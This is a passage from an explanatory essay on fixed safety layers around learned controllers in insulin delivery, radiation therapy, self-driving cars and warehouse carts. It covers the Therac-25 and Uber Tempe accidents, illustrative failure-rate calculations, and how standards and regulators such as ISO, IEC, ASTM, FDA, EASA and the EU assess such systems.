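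Participants in the second trial spent about ten minutes a day longer below range than on their usual systems. This is within the clinical target, and with six people it could be chance. The trial system also differed from the usual ones in much more than its controller, since the usual systems expect users to announce their meals. Staff were also watching the participants, who spent about 36 hours in a hotel before the investigators monitored them remotely at home, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*.

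An advantage of imitation is that makers can run the old and new controllers on any number of the same inputs and measure the differences without involving a patient. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, suggest that making proven controllers more efficient may be the main use of machine learning here in the near term. But Kovatchev also hopes that the network will learn from its wearer's data. After that, its earlier agreement with the original controller in the laboratory could no longer be relied on to show that its doses are safe.

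A freely trained controller would test the surrounding limits much harder, because it might choose doses that the original never would. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) announced a trial of something closer to this, a component trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to give extra insulin. CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* listed the trial as recruiting in May 2025. Participants use AIDANET, the established controller, both with and without the component, so the trial can show whether AIDANET still works with a learned addition, but not what happens when it is replaced.

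### Two controllers behind one safety layer

A better test would keep the safety layer the same and change only the controller. Jacobs and colleagues came close to this in a trial that Rodrigues and colleagues review. Adults with type 1 diabetes used two insulin controllers that respond to exercise. One continuously adjusts the dose using heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch. The other asks the user to confirm that they are exercising and then makes a preset cut to the dose. Both controllers had the same safety layer, a neural network that suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose.

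During a 12-hour session in a clinic, participants spent 1.3 percent of the time (about 9 minutes) below range with the first controller and 2.5 percent (about 18 minutes) with the second. The difference could easily be due to chance. Over the full 76 hours, the figures were 0.96 and 1.30 percent, and no adverse events occurred.

Both combinations performed well, and the controllers differed in more than small details. But nobody used either controller without the safety layer, so the layer may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. Both controllers also came from the same research group, which presumably designed them with that layer in mind.

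Counting interventions would help here, as it would with the X-62A. Avari and colleagues recorded a similar measure in another trial covered by the review, in which a program adjusted meal doses based on similar past meals. Safety limits restricted a median of 5 percent of its recommendations. If the makers changed the program and the figure rose to 40 percent, they would know that the device now relied much more on the limits, even if patients' glucose looked the same.

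### The interlocks missing from Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. It contained no learned model, but it is the best-documented case of a manufacturer removing existing protection because it trusted a new controller.

Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the history of the Therac-25 in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. The danger was that the strong beam could fire without the target in place. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25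 and relied more on software.

In two of the accidents, both in Tyler, Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. Only part of the software registered the correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same software fault in the Therac-20. Students there had been entering treatments in unusual ways, and the machine had been blowing fuses. The hardware had stopped the beam each time, so the fault had only been a nuisance.

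Of these cases, the Therac machines come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same fault occurred on the Therac-20, which had independent interlocks, and on the Therac-25, which relied on software. The machines differed in other ways, but the Therac-20's hardware plainly interrupted the sequence that injured people in Tyler. Good protection can also hide the need for it. The old software had a clean record with the interlocks in place, which must have made them look less necessary.

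AECL's safety analysis didn't correct that impression, because it left out programming errors. A record of each time the interlocks had stopped the beam, and why, might have revealed the fault before AECL built a machine without those interlocks.

### Automatic braking that the new controller switched off

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving computer. Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, worked when a person drove but was off whenever Uber's computer was in control.

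The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives two reasons in its 2019 report on the crash: Uber's and Volvo's radars might have interfered with each other, and the car had no rule for choosing between the two systems' braking commands. Both are integration problems that arose because Volvo had designed the protection for a human driver, who has no radar and sends no electronic braking commands.

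Uber's replacement was weaker. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed any response for one second because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake at full force when braking could no longer prevent a collision, even though full braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. The remaining protection was the human operator, who had been looking at her phone.

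The NTSB reports that Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results should be treated with some caution. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, so it would be wrong to blame the disabled braking alone.

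After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on under computer control. Both conflicts could be solved, but solving them was part of the work of changing the controller. A layer fixed first makes the controller easy to replace only if its designers planned for a different controller, with separate sensors and a clear rule for which command takes priority.

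The X-62A and the Uber car both had a person ready to take over and an automatic safety system that predated the new controller. The Air Force kept the automatic system on, whereas Uber relied on the person.

### Old thresholds and new networks

Makers who designed their checks for a particular model have to adjust them whenever the model changes, even if no check is removed. The clearest example is a monitor that rejects any output below a certain confidence. Suppose a company replaces its network with one that makes half as many mistakes but is more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. The figures are invented and refer to 10,000 decisions.

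| | Old network, threshold 0.80 | New network, threshold 0.80 | New network, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong and rejected | 160 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong and accepted | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Correct but rejected | 500 | 100 | 500 |

With the old threshold, the better network doubles the number of errors that get through. Yet the device would seem to have improved, because total rejections fall from 660 to 120. Moving the threshold to 0.95 solves the problem, but the only way to find that number is to test the new network on decisions whose right answers the company already knows.

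Measuring how many errors get through takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 20 errors per 10,000 decisions, a test on 10,000 labelled decisions might by chance find anywhere from about 11 to 29. A torque limit based on what a knee can withstand doesn't need such a test when the network changes.

Software developers ran into this problem when they built products on other companies' models. Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, studied online services that label images and attach a confidence to each label. At the time, vendors could retrain these models without telling their customers. For one image, the top label changed from "window" (confidence 0.559) to "water transportation" (0.984). A customer's program with a confidence threshold of 0.7 would have rejected the first label and accepted the second.

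The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary fall detector for a care home. The detector looks for a "person" whose shape suddenly becomes horizontal, and sends uncertain cases to staff. Three months later the staff have far too many cases to check, because the recognition service the detector relies on has started to label some people "child".

Cummaudo and colleagues proposed that customers keep their own set of test images and resend them regularly. A program between the customer and the service returns an error if the answers have shifted too far. With 331 images, it detected 1,054 substantial changes in confidence and 2,461 in the set of labels. The program can't correct the thresholds, but it alerts the customer that they need correcting.

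Makers who ship their own network can avoid silent changes by freezing it, and they can automate much of the recalibration. Tourk and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their ankle exoskeleton monitor so that it accepts a fixed share of familiar movement, a method that works for any set of networks. After retraining, makers can apply it again in minutes, using data they already have. But they can't reuse the evidence that the monitor catches unfamiliar movements, since new networks might miss different ones.

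A fixed layer doesn't eliminate all retesting, because a new model may clash with the layer, as the insulin planner and the drone controller trained without its filter did. The user may be just as well protected, but the makers still have to measure how the new combination performs. They don't have to prove the layer again, which may save most of the work for a verified switch but saves very little for a simple clamp.

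### The same order, with different results

In the X-62A, the Therac machines and the Uber car, the protection came before the new controller that replaced or joined the old one. The results were very different, so building the protection first is not enough to keep it working. It also has to stay in place and connected after the controller changes.

None of these machines started with a learned model, so the cases can't show whether a device with a wrapper would have done better or worse. The cases are also a biased sample. Investigators write long reports about machines that kill people, and test programmes publicise their successes. Nobody counts the manufacturers who removed an interlock without consequences, or the old safety systems that stayed in place and failed to help. Organisations that keep a safety system running for more than twenty years are probably careful in other ways too,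 which would improve their record whatever order they worked in.

The accidents suggest that some kinds of protection survive a change of controller better than others. Volvo's emergency braking switched off automatically each time the computer took control. A software update can't remove a mechanical stop like the one in the knee orthosis. But the Therac interlocks were also hardware, and AECL left them out when it designed a new machine. A manufacturer planning a redesign could list every protective function of the old device and name the part that will perform it in the new one. If that part is software, the manufacturer could test it by injecting the faults that the old hardware used to stop.

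## Which order gives an assessor acceptable evidence?

To sell a pump, a cart or an aircraft, a company usually has to convince an assessor, who may work for a regulator, an independent test body or the company itself. None of the main standards and rules fixes when makers choose a learned model. They do put hazard analysis before protective measures, and some give makers a good reason to settle the architecture early. But they also require evidence about the model that work on the control layer can't supply.

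### A ranking of measures

ISO 12100, the international standard on designing safe machinery, and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices, both rank the ways to reduce a risk. Makers should first change the design to remove the hazard or reduce the harm it can do. If that isn't enough, they add protective measures such as guards, alarms and automatic cut-offs. Warnings, instructions and training come last. A motor too weak to injure a knee protects the user even if a cut-off fails to detect a problem or the user doesn't read or follow a warning.

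This ranking holds in whatever order a team does the work, so it doesn't require the control layer to come before the model. A weaker motor ranks above a warning even if the team drafts the warning on the first day of the project and fits the motor in the last week. The ranking also doesn't separate the control layer from the model. ISO 12100 includes the safe design of control systems in its first step, so a torque limit might count as safe design or as protection, depending on how the makers build it.

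The standards do set an order for the work around each risk control measure. Makers describe the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify hazards, estimate the risks, choose measures and check that they work. ISO 14971 then requires them to look for new risks that the measures create. This step should catch a fault like the one in the insulin planner's safety layer, which limited changes in dose and so kept delivering insulin after the planner's output had dropped to zero.

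The ranking can still make it hard for a model-first team to justify its design. Suppose an assessor asks why an orthosis relies on a software monitor to keep the knee from buckling when a damper would have removed most of the danger. Having already built the frame is a poor reason under either standard. European law on medical devices and on machinery contains the same ranking, so the team can't avoid the question by ignoring the standards.

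### Proving the layer instead of the model

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates a machine's ordinary control system from the systems that protect people from it. It grades protective functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and higher levels require a lower failure rate and stricter development. If the learned model belongs to the ordinary control system and its makers claim no integrity level for it, they don't have to develop it to these requirements.

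In return, they can't claim that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, however good it seems, and they need data to support any rate they do claim. They must keep the protective system independent of the control system, and take the control system's foreseeable dangerous failures into account when they specify the protection.

Makers can meet this last condition before choosing a model by assuming that the controller may send any command at any moment, as Hobbs and colleagues do in their proof. The standard's lifecycle runs from hazard analysis through safety requirements to the design of the protective system, and it does not specify when makers choose an ordinary controller.

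ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 extends this thinking to AI by sorting systems according to what the AI does. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system, like the network that predicted bubble collapse in the ultrasound device. At level B, engineers use the AI only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the protection act more often. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. As a technical report, the document gives guidance but no requirements that a company could claim to meet. Since the level depends on the architecture, an assessor can't judge how much evidence the model needs until the makers have settled at least the architecture.

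ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for surrounding a complex aircraft function, such as a neural network, with monitors and recovery functions. According to Cofer, the 2017 edition, which covered unmanned aircraft, was meant to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that this architecture was sufficient. If the FAA accepted this, makers could change the complex function, and even its sensors, without recertifying the whole aircraft. Supporters of a fixed control layer hope for this, but Cofer was describing a goal, not something the FAA had agreed to. The 2021 edition extends the practice to aircraft systems in general.

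An assessor can accept a trusted layer around an unverified model only if the layer is independent of the model, has enough authority, acts in time, and has a verified fallback.

Independence means that no single fault can both cause a dangerous request and disable the control layer. Authority includes physical strength as well as priority. For example, a layer that can cut a cart's motor but has no brake can't hold the cart on a ramp.

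The stopping-distance calculation has to include every delay before the brake engages. The cart in the earlier example travelled at 2 m/s and took 0.2 seconds to engage its brake. If its monitor waits another 0.2 seconds for a second reading to confirm the first, the cart travels 0.8 metres before it starts to slow, twice the 0.4 metres used in the stopping formula.

Finally, makers need to prove or test that the fallback works from every state in which the layer may use it. Uber's test car would not have met this condition, because its fallback was an operator who was looking at her phone.

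### A failure-rate budget for a cart

Suppose a company wants its warehouse cart to hit someone no more than once in 10 million operating hours (the cart figures here are invented). The company can't realistically show this by driving the carts. If they run for *T* hours without hitting anyone, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. It would therefore need 30 million hours without a collision, or 34 years of continuous running with 100 carts. Hobbs and colleagues give one failure per billion flight hours as the limit for the most serious failures in commercial aviation, and demonstrating that would take a hundred times as many hours.

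A safety layer makes the task manageable by splitting the target in two. The company first shows that the model makes a dangerous request at most once in 10,000 hours. This takes 30,000 hours without such a request, which 100 carts can complete in under two weeks. At that rate, the model would make up to 1,000 dangerous requests in 10 million hours, and the layer could miss at most one of them and still meet the target.

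The layer has its own distance sensor. On average it develops a hidden fault once in a million hours, and a test every 1,000 hours finds and repairs any fault. A fault therefore lasts 500 hours on average, so the layer is out of action for 500 hours in a million, or 1/2,000 of the time. It misses

1,000 × 1/2,000 = 0.5

dangerous requests in 10 million hours. Half the budget remains for other causes, such as worn brakes.

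The multiplication is valid only if the layer is no more likely to be faulty when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the company saves money by connecting the model and the layer to the same lidar. If half of the layer's hidden faults came from its distance sensor, the lidar will overstate the distance about five times in 10 million hours. Each time, the model requests more speed because the path looks clear, and the layer approves because it uses the same wrong distance. If every such fault ends in a collision, the shared lidar causes five collisions in those 10 million hours, and the layer's other faults add 0.25.

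| Arrangement | Collisions per 10 million hours |
|---|---|
| Target | 1 |
| Separate sensors, model tested | 0.5 |
| Shared sensor, model tested | 5.25 |
| Separate sensors, nothing known about the model | 10 |

Testing the lidar more often would hardly help. With separate sensors, a fault in the control layer harms nobody until the model makes a mistake, so a test usually finds the fault in time. A fault in a shared sensor causes the mistake and removes the protection at the same time. The deletion test doesn't reveal this problem, because the lidar would remain if the makers deleted the network.

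The last row of the table shows the value of evidence about the model. Without that evidence, the company has to assume that a dangerous request could come at any moment, and therefore that every fault in the layer leads to a collision. It would then need a layer ten times as reliable to meet the target.

The budget partly supports both orders. A second sensor is hardware, so the company should plan for it early. But it can't confirm that this sensor is separate from the model's sensors until it knows which ones the model uses.

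Artificial pancreases have the same problem. A glucose sensor that reads too high misleads both the dosing model and any limiter that relies on it. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) found no agreement on whether safety required a second sensor. With one sensor, an error could go unnoticed until the next finger-prick test, which might be 12 hours away. A second sensor could expose the error but might be impractical, and averaging the two could let a bad reading into the estimate. Blauw and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as the wearer's usual basal rate, if readings stop for more than 10 to 20 minutes, but this doesn't help when the sensor keeps sending wrong values.

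The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since partly addressed this by regulating the sensor. Its rule sets accuracy limits for glucose monitors that connect to automated dosing systems. For example, in the maker's clinical data, no sensor reading may be above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70 mg/dL.

### Aircraft

Aviation comes closest to requiring an order of design, although its rules for learned components are unfinished. Developers assign each part of a system an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety, and the authority reviews their assessment. The existing standards depend on engineers being able to trace the software to its requirements, which they can't do with a neural network.

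Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing joint guidelines to fill this gap. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides on the seventh draft, makers must still assess what would happen if each function failed (a functional hazard assessment). They can't use the guidelines if the learned part needs a level above C.

ARP4754, the established guidelines for developing aircraft systems, lets makers divide a function whose failure would be catastrophic between independent parts, with one part at level A and another as low as level C. A conventional safety layer at level A could therefore bring a network within the scope of the new guidelines. Makers could still pick the network first, but they might then find that no division brings it down to level C. For a dangerous function, this is a strong practical reason to settle the architecture first.

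The first issue of the guidelines will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that finish training before they enter service. That excludes reinforcement learning, which researchers used for the drone and spacecraft-docking controllers, and any network that retrains during operation, as in Neural Simplex. SAE International and EUROCAE had about 1,800 comments to resolve after the first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

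The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Manufacturers can seek approval in the meantime. By 2023, EASA was applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, extra requirements for a particular design.

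EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the AI. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A safety layer offers a similar way to reduce the evidence needed for a learned model, but EASA is writing about tools used in aviation work, so a manufacturer can't assume that the exemption covers a network flying the aircraft.

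### Insulin controllers

When Blauw and colleagues wrote their review, the FDA put artificial pancreas systems in class III, its highest-risk category. In 2019 it created a class II category, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, for software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a connected pump. Pumps and sensors designed for such connections have their own categories, so a company can pair a new controller with a pump that the FDA has already cleared. The interface then exists before the controller, much as supporters of fixing the control layer first would want.

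The FDA's special controls, the conditions for this category, cover both the control layer and the learned model. The maker must specify which sensors and pumps may connect, show that therapy stays safe when communication fails and when it resumes, and submit clinical data that represent the intended users. The special controls don't require the maker to settle the fallback before choosing the algorithm.

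They also don't settle what happens when the maker wants to replace the algorithm later. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. A change made according to the plan then doesn't need a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

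For an insulin controller, the plan might allow the maker to retrain the network twice a year on new data while keeping the inputs, dose cap and fallback the same. The maker would test each version on records it had never used for training, and release it only if predicted time with low glucose did not increase. The maker would have to go back to the FDA before extending the controller to young children or letting the network change its own dose cap, unless the approved plan already covered the change.

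A change control plan and ASTM F3269 are both meant to make updates easier, but they rely on different evidence. Under F3269, the maker relies mainly on a control layer that should keep any new model safe, while under the plan it tests each new model against criteria it agreed with the FDA beforehand. A fixed control layer still helps under the plan, because fewer parts change and the effects are easier to assess, but it doesn't replace the tests. Joint design is harder to fit into the plan, because a maker that revises the layer after seeing how the model behaves can't easily describe the revision in advance.

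In Europe, replacing the model may also have legal consequences. The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, and its requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028. Under the amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, a company can keep selling a type of system already on the market by that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A new network might count as a significant change even if every limit around it stays the same.

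### Machinery

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The makers of a warehouse cart could write that limit before they have a model. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. This gives makers a reason to keep learned components out of those functions, whichever part they design first.

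Until July 2026, the AI Act's technical requirements were also due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The amendment moved them into the machinery rules, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect of these additions will depend on their wording. A company designing a cart today therefore knows which AI Act provisions the new text must reflect, but not exactly what evidence it will need.

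A strong control layer may not exempt the model from these requirements. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A network that only steers the cart might meet the second condition. Its makers could argue that its failure endangers nobody as long as a verified control layer can stop the cart, but the definition doesn't specify whether to take such protection into account.

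### Evidence that the device does its job

Supporters of choosing the model first rightly argue that a limit on an actuator is not evidence that the device helps anyone. Makers therefore need evidence about the model, however well they have built the control layer.

Medical rules support this reply most clearly. The FDA requires clinical performance data for an insulin controller because failing to treat diabetes is itself dangerous. In aviation, EASA's AI assurance includes evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants about their data and validation evidence before discussing detailed routes to approval. An applicant with a trained prototype can answer those questions much better than one with only a specification.

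Machinery rules support the reply less because they mainly concern health and safety. A cart that stands still all day may comply with them even though it does no work. Accuracy matters more if the model counts as high-risk AI, because the AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over include requirements for accuracy, robustness and data quality.

Assessors need evidence about the model, which is a reason to test one early, but early results can't replace tests of the finished device. An assessor who had only seen the drone controller fly without its safety filter would have approved performance that the finished drone couldn't deliver.
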